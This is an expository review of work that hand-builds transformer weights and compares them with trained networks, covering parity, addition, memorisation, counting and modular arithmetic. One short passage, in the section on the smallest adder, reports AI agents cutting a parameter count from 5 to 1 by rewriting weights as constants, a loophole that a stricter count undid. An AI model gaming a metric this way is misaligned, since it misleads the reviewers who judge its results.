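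No one-layer transformer can compute parity at every length, whatever its weights, because Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved that the average sensitivity of such transformers grows hardly faster than the square root of n. Chiang and Cholak's construction needs only two layers, but its position encodings depend on the length of the string. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2025) removes that requirement and uses three layers. The 2026 paper needs four layers and also works when tokens can't attend to later ones, as in language models. One part of its position encoding is the position to the tenth power, which for the thousandth token is 10³⁰. Its weights are in principle more realistic than the earlier ones, but training is unlikely to find them.

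Unlike parity over the whole string, parity over a few bits keeps a low sensitivity as the string gets longer. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Attention Learning is Needed to Efficiently Learn Parity Function*, proved that gradient descent can learn it with one head for each relevant bit and a number of weights that does not depend on the string's length. Their proof sets the MLP's weights to suitable values in advance and trains only the attention. If the attention is frozen and the MLP is trained instead, either the number of heads or the size of the MLP's weights has to grow with the length.

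In practice, training can fail even on these small parities if the data offer an easier rule that is partly right. In experiments reported in *Sometimes less is more* (2026), transformers often failed to minimise the loss on complex features when such a shortcut was available. The paper suggests that varied data may also weaken the useful part of the gradient relative to the noise, but does not test this.

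### Addition: training finds the construction

*Position Coupling* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) reports a case where the trained attention closely resembles the hand-built one. The task is to add two long numbers. Normally, every token in a sequence has its own position number. With position coupling, digits of the same significance share a position number, so the hundreds digits of both numbers and of the answer all have the same one. The model writes the answer from the last digit to the first, as people do on paper.

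Cho and colleagues proved by construction that a transformer with one layer and two heads can add numbers whose length can grow exponentially with the embedding dimension. With 37 dimensions, the limit is 1,022 digits. One head fetches the two digits to add, and the other fetches the information needed to work out the carry.

Suppose the model is adding 653 and 049 and has already written the last two digits of the answer, 02. For the hundreds digit, the first head attends to 6 and 0. The second head attends to the tens digits, 5 and 4, and to the 0 already written below them. Since 5 + 4 is 9 but the written digit is 0, a carry from the units must have made the sum 10, which carries 1 into the hundreds. The hundreds digit is therefore 6 + 0 + 1 = 7.

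A trained network with one layer and two heads had the same pattern. Cho and colleagues trained it on numbers of up to five digits and averaged its attention over 10,000 six-digit problems. One head attended to the two digits for the sum and the other to the three for the carry. They compared the attention patterns by eye and did not compare the weights or the MLP, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of complete tables. But the learned method clearly carries over to longer numbers. One-layer models with four heads, trained on up to 30 digits, added 200-digit numbers with a median accuracy above 95%.

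The shared labels supplied part of the solution before training began, because they mark which digits belong together. One-layer networks with ordinary position labels were hard to train. Without any position information, they can't represent addition, because the order of the digits doesn't affect their output. Their best possible accuracy is 6.2% for three-digit numbers and 0.13% for five-digit ones.

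The task also leaves few alternatives, because a single layer has to fetch the right digits for each answer digit, and any successful attention pattern will show this. But in Elimadi's majority network, very different attention patterns led to the same output, so there was little reason to expect training to settle on the one a person would choose. The labels are only part of the explanation, though. Cho and colleagues point out that Quirke and Barez had found separate heads for sums and carries in a one-layer model trained on five-digit addition without position coupling.

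Models with one to five layers did about equally well, and six-layer models did slightly worse on long numbers. The construction extends to any depth, however, and the best six-layer runs were nearly perfect. Cho and colleagues suspect that the deeper models sometimes learn shortcuts that work only at the lengths seen in training.

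## Writing the weights by hand as a test of understanding

Someone who understands how a network performs a task should be able to write weights that perform it in the same way. The 2021 exercises in setting weights applied this idea to algorithms that the reader already knew. The test is harder for a trained network whose algorithm nobody knows. Someone who can't write the weights is probably missing part of the explanation, but even weights that work may solve the task differently from the trained network.

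### A hidden rule on a grid

In February 2023, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper published a trained transformer and challenged others to find the rule behind its training labels and the mechanism that produced its answers. The network reads two whole numbers, x and y, each from 0 to 112, followed by a constant third token, and outputs 0 or 1. The possible inputs form a 113-by-113 grid of 12,769 cells. The network has one layer, with eight attention heads and an MLP of 1,024 units. Casper trained it on about half the cells, and it labels 98.6% of the whole grid correctly.

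The code for the rule appears in a hackathon report by Goldstein (2023), *Embedding and Transformer Synthesis*. It calculates a score z for each cell:

1. Round x^1.5 down to a whole number, take the remainder after division by 8, and subtract 5.
2. Add 3 if x² < 200√y.
3. Subtract 2 if y² < 600√x.
4. If z is now below −3 and y < 133 − x, add 5.5.
5. The label is 1 if z is at least 0, and 0 otherwise.

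Within a row, x is fixed, so step 1 gives a constant and the label can change only where one of the three inequalities involving y starts or stops holding. In row 21, z starts at −5. For y from 0 to 4, steps 3 and 4 raise it to −1.5, so the label is 0. From 5 to 52, step 2 also applies, so z is 1.5 and the label is 1. From 53 on, only step 2 applies, so z is −2 and the label is 0. Every row changes colour at most twice.

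### Memorised shapes or patterns for each row

Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn began by replacing each head's attention with its average over all inputs. The altered network still matched the original on 92.9% of cells, so they treated the variation in attention as noise. With attention fixed, the heads add a contribution from x to a contribution from y.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that two directions in the residual stream carried most of the information. The network outputs 1 roughly when the total along each direction passes a threshold, with the MLP acting as an AND gate. Four lists of 114 numbers, plus the thresholds, reproduced 91.5% of the original network's labels. They concluded that the network had memorized the shapes on the grid and interpolated the missing cells, so nobody could recover the rule from its weights. Casper declared the challenge solved, with the caveat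 that the rule was still missing.

They also tested the explanation by swapping internal values between inputs wherever the explanation implied a swap should make no difference. After all the permitted swaps, the network still labelled 94.1% of the grid correctly, a drop of 4.5 percentage points. This supports the explanation as an approximation, but the drop means it leaves something out.

Rick Goldstein thought it left out a good deal. Leaving one head active and averaging only the other seven raised agreement with the original network from 92.9% to 97.1%, and leaving a second head active raised it to 98.9%, so the variation in attention was not just noise. Goldstein also identified four MLP units that by themselves matched 98.7% of the network's labels. One pushes a whole row towards 1, and the others push the left or right part of a row towards 0 or 1.

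On this account, the network has learned the pattern of each row but puts some of the boundaries slightly in the wrong place. A simple classifier could read x perfectly from the last position after attention, but y only 78% of the time. This could explain why the network's mistakes fall near the boundaries, which Casper thought the first solution had left unexplained.

In both explanations, the network adds contributions from x and y and applies thresholds to the result, without calculating x^1.5 or a remainder. The remainder changes irregularly from row to row, so a network that reproduces every row's pattern has also memorised something. Goldstein suggested that a network could combine a coherent algorithm for colouring rows with interpolation to find the boundaries.

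### An exact reconstruction of the rule

To test the explanation, Goldstein used a program to write the weights of a one-layer transformer instead of training it. The embedding of y contains the number y, and the embedding of x contains the points where row x changes colour. For row 40, which changes from 0 to 1 between y = 64 and y = 65, the stored value is 64.5. One head copies x's information to the last position and another copies y's. An MLP unit then computes max(0, y − 64.5), which is positive exactly where the label should be 1.

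Rows with two changes needed a step that Goldstein had not expected. Four units handle row 21:

| Unit computes | Active for | Votes for | Weight of vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 − y | y up to 4 | 0 | 1,000 |
| y − 4.5 | y from 5 | 1 | 10 |
| 52.5 − y | y up to 52 | 1 | 10 |
| y − 52.5 | y from 53 | 0 | 1,000 |

At y = 53, the second unit gives 48.5 × 10 = 485 votes for label 1, and the fourth gives 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 votes for label 0. Label 0 is correct and wins, but with equal weights it would have lost by 0.5 to 48.5. Units that vote for a region at the edge of the grid therefore get 100 times the weight of units that vote for a band in the middle. This is only just enough, since a band two columns wider would make the output wrong.

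The finished network has 26 MLP units and 30 embedding dimensions and labels all 12,769 cells correctly. This proves that the architecture can represent the rule and that Goldstein's row-by-row method, with the added step, is complete, but not that Casper's network uses the method.

Casper's network gets about 180 cells wrong. The hand-built network gets them right, so it reproduces Casper's rule rather than Casper's network. Goldstein calculated the boundaries from the rule's code, whereas Casper's network was trained only on labelled examples.

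Goldstein found an internal difference between the trained and hand-built networks. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal state, predicted the trained network's output from its state before the MLP with 85.2% accuracy, but reached only 75.5% on the hand-built network. Goldstein then moved some of the subtraction from the MLP into the attention step, and the hand-built network's figure rose to 84.0%. Both hand-built versions label every cell correctly, so their outputs cannot show which is closer to the trained network. The 84.0% is weak evidence, because Goldstein made the change after seeing the mismatch and other designs might score the same. Goldstein was slightly less confident in the explanation afterwards.

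Another experiment added random noise to the embedding of y. The hand-built network made mistakes near the boundaries, as the trained one does, though in one region the errors looked different. Any network that compares a sum with a threshold is likely to make mistakes near the threshold, including one that works as Heimersheim and Hobbhahn described, so the location of the errors is weak evidence for choosing between the two explanations.

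### Predicting the mechanism before looking

*Computation in Superposition: Two Handcrafted Models* constructs a solution by hand and then checks whether training finds it. The network receives a first name and a last name and must recognise the full names of eight athletes, accepting "Babe Ruth" but rejecting "Peyton Ruth".

The hand-built network has six MLP units. Each is active when the first name and the last name both belong to athletes in its own group of four. A real name activates three units and a false combination activates at most two, so a threshold of 2.5 separates them.

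A trained network with six units used this mechanism only in part. A couple of its units counted as evidence for real names, as predicted, but others worked in pairs. Each pair gives every first name a score and the matching last name the opposite score, for example +1 for Babe and −1 for Ruth. The scores of a real name therefore cancel. Those of a false combination leave a remainder, which activates one of the two units and counts against the name.

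This led to a second hand-built network, which needs only two units for any number of athletes as long as no first or last name occurs twice. Training could also find the two-unit solution, and did so reliably when the scores started out negative. The first construction did not match much of the trained network, but it gave the researchers a specific prediction to check, and through the mismatch they discovered a method they had not thought of.

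### A challenge to memorise random pairs

In 2026, two researchers launched a public challenge based on hand-coding a network's weights. The network reads two tokens and must output the right label for the pair. The researchers choose the pairs at random and assign the labels without any pattern, so the network can only memorise them. The researchers hope to learn how language models look up facts, such as which sport an athlete plays.

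They first trained many versions of a one-layer transformer, adding or removing one component at a time, and measured how many facts each version could learn without error. Adding an MLP increased the number by 60% to 373%. In most versions, constant attention stored more facts than learned attention, by up to 39%. Removing attention altogether and using a separate embedding table for each position worked better still. Learned attention can always reproduce constant attention, so it must have done worse because it was harder to train.

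One combination of components did almost as badly as having no MLP, and the organisers couldn't explain why. A reader copied into it the weights of a network without normalisation that had learned 672 facts. The combination then got all 672 right, because normalisation here only multiplies all the logits by the same positive number, which can't change which label scores highest. The design could therefore hold more than the 504 facts it had reached when trained directly, but training didn't find the weights to do so.

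The organisers based the challenge on a simplified network with two embedding tables, a layer of MLP units and an output table. Entrants may use formulas, step-by-step procedures or even ridge regression (a standard method of fitting a linear model), but not gradient descent or any other general-purpose optimiser. The method is supposed to amount to an explanation of how the network stores facts.

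A network's score is the largest number of facts it can store while getting all, or at least 90%, of them right. In a separate hybrid category, entrants design the embeddings and train the output weights. The organisers compare capacity at a given network size and how it grows with size.

The paper's own construction gives each label a set of MLP units that must all be inactive when that label is correct. For example, suppose the pairs (3, 7), (3, 2) and (5, 8) are red. The embedding weights into one of the units for "red" are −1 for 3 in first position, 0 for 5 in first position and 8 in second position, and +1 for everything else. Each red pair then adds up to 0, so the unit stays inactive. The pair (5, 7) adds up to 1, so the unit becomes active and lowers the score of "red".

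The unit is also inactive for any other pair that starts with 3, whatever its label. Another of red's units then has to rule red out, or "red" ties with the correct label. Ties are acceptable when 90% accuracy is enough, but a single one can prevent a perfect score.

| Compared with fully trained networks | At least 90% of facts right | All facts right |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded | 9.7 times fewer facts | 27 times fewer at one size, and the gap widens |
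| Hybrid | 3.5 times fewer facts | 3.5 times fewer facts |

The factor of about 9.7 therefore applies only at 90% accuracy. At that level, capacity grows as the model's width to the power of 1.93 for the hand-coded networks and 1.97 for the trained ones. Both exponents are close to 2, so capacity is roughly proportional to the number of parameters.

The organisers also compared the weights and the activity of the units. In their construction, the set of silent units identifies the label, whereas the trained networks seem to use patterns of active units. Better capacity alone would not have removed this difference.

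*Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* (2025), an earlier study of random tables, applied the same standard. A trained network stored about 2 bits per parameter, while the author's best construction stored 1.58. The author concluded that the exact mechanism was still unexplained.

### Replies and better constructions

The organisers already had a perfect construction for a slightly larger network, with one more MLP unit than input tokens. The first token switches off every unit except its own and one that is always on. The second token writes the label's number into the first token's unit. This stores every possible pair, but only two units are active for any fact, and the organisers thought it looked nothing like a trained network.

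One reader proposed using the same trick in smaller networks by ignoring first tokens that have no unit. With half as many units as tokens, the network could store half of all possible pairs. But it would get only about half of a random list of facts right, or slightly more with lucky guesses, well below the 90% the challenge requires.

*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025), which the organisers found just before they published, was a better starting point. It treats the facts as a system of linear equations and solves for the weights. In preliminary tests, an adapted version of this method beat both the hand-coded and the hybrid networks, but still did much worse than trained networks.

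One of the organisers then reported, in reply to a reader, that AI agents working on the challenge had found hand-coded solutions about as good as the trained ones, and sometimes slightly better. The organiser had not yet published these solutions. The agents' new goal was to find solutions whose weights and activity also look like those of trained networks, apparently because matching the number of facts stored had not shown how trained networks store them.

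*MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler recipe for storing facts. Each fact links a key vector, such as the one for "France", to a value vector, such as the one for "Paris". The MLP multiplies the input by each of two random matrices, then multiplies the results entry by entry. The output weights are an average over all the facts, with each value paired with its transformed key.

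Given a query, the network returns a sum of all the stored values, each weighted by how similar its key is to the query. On average, this similarity is proportional to the square of the inner product of the key and the query. For random vectors of length 1 in 100 dimensions, a key's similarity to itself is 1 and its similarity to another key is typically about 0.01, so the right value gets the most weight.

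For F facts, the recipe needs a number of parameters proportional to F log F, the best possible rate. Garcia and colleagues report that it stays within a factor of 6 to 10 of trained MLPs. Inside a transformer, a version that fits the output by least squares stays within a factor of 3. They call this "constructive, rather than mechanistic" interpretability, because anyone who builds an MLP from a formula knows exactly how it stores its facts. They leave open whether the theory describes the MLPs in existing language models.

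Testing a hand-built part inside a trained network can also make the part look better than it is, because the rest of the network may learn to do some of its work. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), the paper behind the post, repeated the transformer experiment with a looser criterion that required only 99% accuracy in training. Most networks then stored two to eight times as many facts with the same number of parameters, whether their MLPs were hand-built or trained. The weakest constructions caught up the most. The paper's explanation is that the surrounding attention layer had learned to store some of the facts itself.

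Other studies have looked for a closer match than equal capacity. The 2025 construction paper proposes a measure of how easily a network can distinguish its output vectors, which predicts the capacity of both constructed and trained MLPs with an R² above 97%. For a single linear layer, *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) derives p log p = d²/2, where p is the number of facts that fit into d dimensions. It also predicts the spectrum of the trained weights, meaning how strongly the layer stretches different directions. This is a stricter test of the explanation, because two layers can have the same capacity but different spectra.

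### The smallest adder

In April 2026, the records in the AdderBoard contest for adding ten-digit numbers were 10 parameters for hand-coded entries and 62 for trained ones. In October, Ganesan (2026) reported in *Infinity Machine* a 5-parameter adder that an AI agent designed from the rules in eight minutes for $1.05. It passed all 10,010 test sums. Among trained entries, one contestant has reached 57 parameters, and raised the share of random starts that succeeded from about 10% to 100% by giving the network many sums with carries early in training.

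These numbers depend heavily on what counts as a parameter. Papailiopoulos counts each distinct value once, however often the network uses it, and does not count fixed position encodings, so the count can leave out part of the solution. If every number has ten digits followed by one separator, matching digits are 11 places apart. An encoding that repeats every 11 places lines them up without adding to the count, and the 5-parameter adder uses such an encoding.

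*Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*, the write-up of a 36-parameter entry, compares ways to count its parameters. The approach has 95 parameters if every non-zero weight counts, 36 if direct copying doesn't count, and about 12 if it uses a more standard position encoding and embeddings don't count. In the entry's code, *TinyAdder*, a value used in many places also counts as a single parameter.

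Ganesan's agents took this further in the session after the 5-parameter result, reducing the count to one in two and a half minutes by rewriting four of the weights as constants in the program. The network still did the same calculation, and a stricter count put it back at 5. The agents had pointed out the loophole when asked about risks for a reviewer. Ganesan also lists an earlier 6-parameter entry as disputed and gives 10 as the previous record under strict counting.

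Such rules probably favour hand-coded entries, because a person can choose zeros, exact copies and repeated values, while training rarely produces them unless the designer builds them in. The gap between 5 and 57 is therefore a poor measure of how much more capacity training needs.

The hand-coded adders can also be very unlike what training would produce. The 36-parameter network uses attention that shrinks tenfold with each position to give every digit its place value. It holds the whole sum as a single number and reads the answer off one digit at a time. This method needs more precision than networks normally have in training, and the author doubts that a transformer could feasibly learn it.

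AdderBoard doesn't require entrants to compare mechanisms, and neither does the separate competition for trained models described in Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition*. Both require at least 99% accuracy on 10,000 random sums, out of about 10²⁰ possible ones, so two adders can pass and still fail on different sums.

### Errors and interventions

The two hand-built name networks give the same outputs but fail differently when a unit is deleted. Both correctly classify all 64 combinations of the eight first names and eight last names. Deleting one unit from the six-unit network makes it reject four of the eight real athletes, though it still rejects every false combination. Deleting one unit from the two-unit network makes it accept 28 of the 56 false combinations, though it still accepts all eight athletes. An explanation based on one network would therefore predict the wrong kind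 of failure for the other, even though their outputs match when both are intact.

Goldstein's reconstruction matches the rule, but to match the trained network's errors it would have to get the same 180 or so cells wrong. The best adders and memorisers also pass when judged only on correct answers. None of these constructions has passed a full comparison of errors or of responses to interventions. For a one-layer network without an MLP, a construction that agreed with the trained network on the tables B and D and on the attention weights would pass all three tests.

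Goldstein has suggested replacing parts of a trained network with hand-built ones. A replacement has to match the form of the original part's output as well as the final answer, because the rest of the network depends on that form. The other parts must stay frozen, or they may learn to compensate for the replacement's faults. Goldstein also notes that a component may do several jobs, so a replacement could reproduce one and lose the others.

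Hand-coding may also be too demanding a standard. One reply to the memorisation challenge argued that it is much easier to find structure that already exists in a network than to invent it. Someone might therefore be able to find and remove a fact in a trained network without being able to build a network that stores facts equally well.

How closely hand-written weights have to match a trained network depends on their purpose. Correct outputs are enough to prove that an architecture can represent a solution, as the one-number weights for Count01 do. To predict where a trained network will fail, the hand-written weights also have to make the same errors. To predict what happens when someone deletes a unit or edits a fact, they have to respond to the change as the trained network does.

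## The geometry of embeddings across many trained copies

The result of comparing hand-built and trained weights depends on which trained copy the researcher examines. The seed, a number that determines the random starting weights, can change which solution training finds. On Count01, for example, only some of the one-head models learned to count perfectly. The finding that AlphaToe's position embeddings separate the two players comes from a single copy.

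Two copies can also contain the same solution and look unrelated, so a researcher first has to know which differences are real.

### What stays the same between copies

Training from different seeds produces arbitrary rotations of the residual stream, which don't affect the outputs. Comparing the third entry of square 5's embedding in two copies therefore makes no sense. It is better to compare the angle between the embeddings of squares 5 and 1, which rotation doesn't change.

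Comparing angles also has a weakness. If a network doesn't normalise its embeddings, its other weights can compensate for any invertible linear change to them, including one that stretches some directions more than others. In the original hand-built free-square model, the embeddings of squares 1 to 8 are at right angles, and each is at 111° to the embedding of square 9. A single linear change turns these nine vectors into the corners of the regular simplex, where every pair is at 97°. If the other weights compensate, the tables B and D stay exactly the same.

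| Quantity | After a rotation | After any invertible linear change |
|---|---|---|
| Single entries of an embedding | different | different |
| Angles between embeddings | same | different |
| Rank of the embedding table | same | same |
| B, D and the attention weights | same | same |

A table's exact rank is of little use in trained networks, because small errors usually make it as high as the table's dimensions allow. Researchers instead look at the table's singular values, which measure the strength of its independent directions. If the largest is hundreds of times larger than the second largest, the table effectively has rank 1.

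Attention ratios are also comparable, because the ratio between two tokens' attention weights is e raised to the difference between their scores, regardless of the other tokens in the sequence.

### An untested prediction

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether trained copies form the simplex on the set complement task. Zsámboki and colleagues judged their 260,000 networks by their outputs and did not measure the embeddings. A simple test would be to check whether all 36 angles between the nine embeddings are close to 97°.

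A network with a different geometry could still solve the task, and even use the same mechanism. If a network normalises its embeddings, any nine vectors of equal length can solve the task as long as they sum to zero and span all eight dimensions. A linear map turns them into the simplex, and the other weights can include that map. Summing to zero puts nine conditions on the 36 angles, which leaves 27 free to vary. Measuring the angles would therefore show which arrangement training tends to produce. Testing whether the mechanism matches the hand-built one would require checking D, whose off-diagonal entries should all be equal after the harmless shifts.

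Weight decay is one reason to expect the simplex. If it acts on both the embeddings and the output weights, it favours the smallest weights that produce a given table, and for the direct path of the symmetrical free-square model those weights form a simplex. But Zsámboki and colleagues switched weight decay off for embeddings, as is usual, so this effect would have been weaker in their networks.

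### One explanation for 151 copies

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 copies of a transformer to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each copy has one layer, one attention head, 32 dimensions and no MLP. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

The researchers worked out how one copy solved the task, then measured the same quantities in all 151 copies. The attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. On average, raising a number by 1 raised its attention score by 1.236, with a standard deviation of 0.056 across copies. Each number therefore gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is 1 smaller. If the input is 12, 40, 7 and 31, then 40 gets tens of thousands of times as much attention as 31.

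The table of attention scores in these copies has effectively rank 1, since its first singular value is about 620 times its second. The scores depend on the number the head attends to and hardly at all on the last number in the sequence, which supplies the query. In D, each number raises its own score by about 22 more than it raises the other scores on average. The direct path and the positions of the numbers contribute very little.

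The attention must be steep enough to handle the hardest inputs, which contain the largest number once and the next number down three times, such as 40, 39, 39 and 39. With perfect copying, the model outputs 40 only if 40 gets more than three times as much attention as a single 39, so its attention score must be higher by more than ln 3, or about 1.10. The trained average of 1.236 is just above this minimum. It gives 40 about 53% of the attention and the three 39s together 47%, a lead of only about 1.5 logits. The average may be close to the minimum by coincidence, because only 252 of the 16.8 million possible sequences have this form.

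The explanation has a small gap, which recurs across the copies. For numbers below about 7, the largest entry in a number's row of D is not always the entry for that number, so copying can fail. This affects the answer only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about one random sequence in 7,000. Such sequences were presumably too rare for training to correct the problem.

Gross and colleagues then used the explanation to prove lower bounds on accuracy. Where a proof doesn't describe part of the network, it has to assume the worst about that part. A good explanation should therefore give a short proof with a high bound. They tried 102 kinds of proof on every copy, including these four:

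| What the proof uses | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it runs every sequence | 2⁴⁰ | 99.9% |
| The separate routes through the network | 2²⁵ | 98.5% |
| Also the way attention rises with size | 2²¹ | 83.2% |
| Also simplified tables for the attention scores and the direct path | 2²² | 62.7% |

The 98.5% proof relies on the algebra that ruled out a one-head win detector. That algebra turns the right answer's lead over a rival into a sum of terms, one for each token. Once the largest and last numbers are fixed, the worst sequence has the single most harmful number in every remaining place. The proof therefore has to check only sequences with at most three different numbers.

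The networks are almost always right, but the explanation is too incomplete to guarantee more than 83.2% accuracy, because many small deviations from it have no pattern that Gross and colleagues could find. When they approximated each of the matrices behind the attention scores by its strongest direction, each approximation left a small error. In the real network these errors stay small in combination, but a proof has to allow for the worst combination, which is orders of magnitude larger. Gross and colleagues call these errors "structureless noise" and suspect that there is often no short explanation for why they don't build up.

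This remainder varies in size between copies. The same kind of proof gave higher bounds for copies whose attention table was closer to rank 1, so the bounds also measure how well the shared explanation fits each copy.

Gross and colleagues had the least success in shortening the part of the proof about copying. The network embeds 64 numbers in only 32 dimensions, so the embeddings can't all be at right angles to each other, yet the head copies almost all of the numbers correctly. Gross and colleagues could check this by multiplying out the matrices, but they couldn't explain how the arrangement of the embeddings makes the copying work.

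### Two ways to count

The 151 copies all had the same architecture. Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová varied the architecture in *Counting in Small Transformers* (2024, revised for publication in 2025) to see how it changes the solution. Their models had to replace each token in a sequence with the number of times it occurs there, so A, B, D, D, B, B becomes 1, 3, 2, 2, 3, 3. The main experiments used sequences of ten tokens and a vocabulary of 32.

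The hand-built solutions are of two kinds. In relation-based counting, attention compares the tokens with one another. In inventory-based counting, attention only mixes the tokens, and the MLP has a separate unit for every token in the vocabulary.

| Strategy | What finds the matching tokens | Embedding dimensions | MLP units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation-based | attention | 32 | 1 |
| Inventory-based | MLP | 32 | 32 |

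These are the sizes for exact constructions with embeddings at right angles, apart from any shared component.

Relation-based counting uses a counting direction, a component that the designer adds to every token's embedding. Suppose the attention has no softmax and gives a weight of 2 to equal tokens and 1 to different ones. At a B in the example, the head adds three 2s and three 1s, so its output along the counting direction is 9. The output is 8 at a D and 7 at the A. Each extra occurrence of a token raises the output by 1, so a single MLP unit can compute the count z. The output weights can then give each possible count c a score of 2cz − c², which is highest when c equals z.

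A softmax removes this signal. Its weights always add up to one, and every token has the same amount of the counting direction, so the weighted average is the same for every sequence. Adding a marker token at the start of the sequence solves the problem. If the marker gets as much attention as each matching token and all other tokens get almost none, its weight is about 1/2 for a token that occurs once, 1/3 for two occurrences and 1/4 for three. The MLP can compute the count from this weight.

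Constant attention is enough for inventory-based counting. At a B token, the residual stream contains one full B plus the sequence average, where B has a weight of 3/6. The MLP unit for B therefore receives 1.5, subtracts 1 and outputs 0.5, which is the count divided by the length. The unit for D receives only 2/6, so it outputs 0. The win detector's MLP has one unit per line for much the same reason, since the attention step doesn't do the comparison.

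Behrens and colleagues trained five copies at each of 196 combinations of embedding width and MLP size, for each type of attention. The results largely matched the hand-built constructions. Models with the marker, or with token-dependent attention and no softmax, could count almost perfectly with a single MLP unit once the embedding was wide enough. Models with a softmax and no marker came close to 100% accuracy only when the embedding width and the number of MLP units were both at least as large as the vocabulary.

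The internal workings of the trained models matched the hand-built solution less exactly. The best copy with two MLP units used the marker and reached 99.9% accuracy. The angles between its embeddings clustered around one value for pairs of ordinary tokens and around another for an ordinary token paired with the marker. The marker's share of attention depended on the count, and artificially changing this share changed the MLP's answer, as relation-based counting predicts. But the attention head gave less attention to matching tokens than to different ones, the reverse of the hand-built pattern. For sequences of fixed length, this would make the marker's share rise with the count instead of falling.

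A copy with fixed attention and 64 MLP units looked much more like the inventory. At each position, the head gave the token itself a weight of about 0.16 and each of the other nine about 0.09, whatever the tokens were. The MLP's answer depended mainly on how much of the current token the mixture contained.

These two copies were chosen for their accuracy, so they don't show how often each mechanism appears. It is also unclear which mechanism a network uses when it has room for both. Behrens and colleagues examined the singular values of the MLP's input weights in accurate models with at least 32 dimensions and 32 units. When only the inventory was possible, the weights had 32 strong directions, one per token. When both strategies were possible, one direction was often much stronger than the rest, as relation-based counting would predict, but the singular values still dropped slightly after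 the 32nd. The networks may therefore combine the two strategies.

Fewer than 32 dimensions can also be enough. The embeddings then overlap, and trained models with few dimensions tend to count too high. Small errors disappear, however, because the answer must be a whole number. With a softmax to suppress the overlaps, the required number of dimensions grows only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Behrens and colleagues wrote working weights with four dimensions, using the marker. Training produced no such solution in any copy, possibly because it needs extremely precise numbers.

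*Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) compares one-layer transformers on counting, modular arithmetic and addition with carrying. It reports that splitting the MLP into several parts, with each token using only some of them, can move computation into the attention layer. The effect was strongest for addition with carrying.

### Circles for modular addition

Researchers have compared the geometry of trained copies most thoroughly on modular addition, which is addition that starts again at zero on reaching some number n. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 8 + 6 = 2.

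*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how small transformers learned this task. The researchers were studying grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to answer new ones correctly. They found that the networks turned addition into rotation around a circle. This mechanism grew gradually while the networks still relied on memorised answers, and the memorising components disappeared afterwards.

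In two dimensions of the embedding space, the number a has coordinates cos(2πfa/n) and sin(2πfa/n), where the whole number f is the frequency. With f = 1, the numbers go round a circle in order. On the 12-hour clock, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Adding the angles gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, the position of 2. The network adds the angles through identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, so it has to multiply parts of the two embeddings. Researchers attributed this multiplication to attention.

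In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this algorithm the clock. They also trained a similar network with constant attention, which can't multiply its inputs, and it appeared to use a different algorithm, the pizza. This network averages the two embeddings. For 8 and 6, the average points towards 210°, halfway between them. The MLP doubles this angle to 420°, which is 60° again.

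The pizza has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The average of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the average of 2 and 8, though the sums are 8 and 10. In general, the score for an answer c is

|cos(πf(a − b)/n)| × cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n).

The clock algorithm's score has the second factor but not the first, which depends on the distance between a and b. If the correct answer's score varies with that distance, this suggests that the model uses the pizza algorithm.

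Zhong and colleagues used n = 59, where no two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle, but some are close enough to cause mistakes. With only one circle kept from its embeddings, the constant-attention network had an accuracy of 32.8%, which fell to zero at certain distances between the inputs. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, because pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on the others. With one circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. The network with ordinary attention reached 100% accuracy with three circles, and its accuracy did not depend on the distance between the inputs even with one.

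Zhong and colleagues studied the pizza algorithm's doubling step by listing the MLP's outputs for every input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that this treats the MLP as a black box, and tries to explain how the MLP doubles the angle.

### Lining up the circles

Each copy uses a few frequencies of its own, so the same number sits at different places in different copies. With f = 17 and n = 59, neighbours on the circle differ by 7, because 17 × 7 = 119, which is 1 more than 2 × 59. The numbers around the circle are therefore 0, 7, 14, 21 and so on. Relabelling these as 0, 1, 2 and 3 makes the circle look like one with f = 1. The relabelling preserves addition, meaning that if two numbers add up to a third, so do their new labels. It is therefore a symmetry of the task, like a quarter turn of a tic-tac-toe board.

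In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues relabelled the circles in this way for many architectures, seeds and values of n. After relabelling, the units in the first MLP layer of clock networks, pizza networks and plain MLPs looked much the same. Each unit's input was close to one wave in a plus one wave in b.

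They describe the common method as an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which breaks a problem into smaller remainders. If a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 after division by 7 and 10 after division by 13, it must be 10. When n is prime, it has no such factors, so each circle instead supports a group of answers that lie close together on it, and only the right answer has strong support on all the circles.

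With n = 59, a single circle gives the right answer the highest score, but if that score is 1, the answer's neighbours on the circle score 0.994. Adding frequencies widens the gap. McCracken and colleagues proved a bound for clock-like scores with random frequencies. For n = 59, it implies that four frequencies have at least an even chance of giving the right answer a lead of more than 10% of the maximum score. For n = 5,900, eight frequencies are enough for the same guarantee. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of n.

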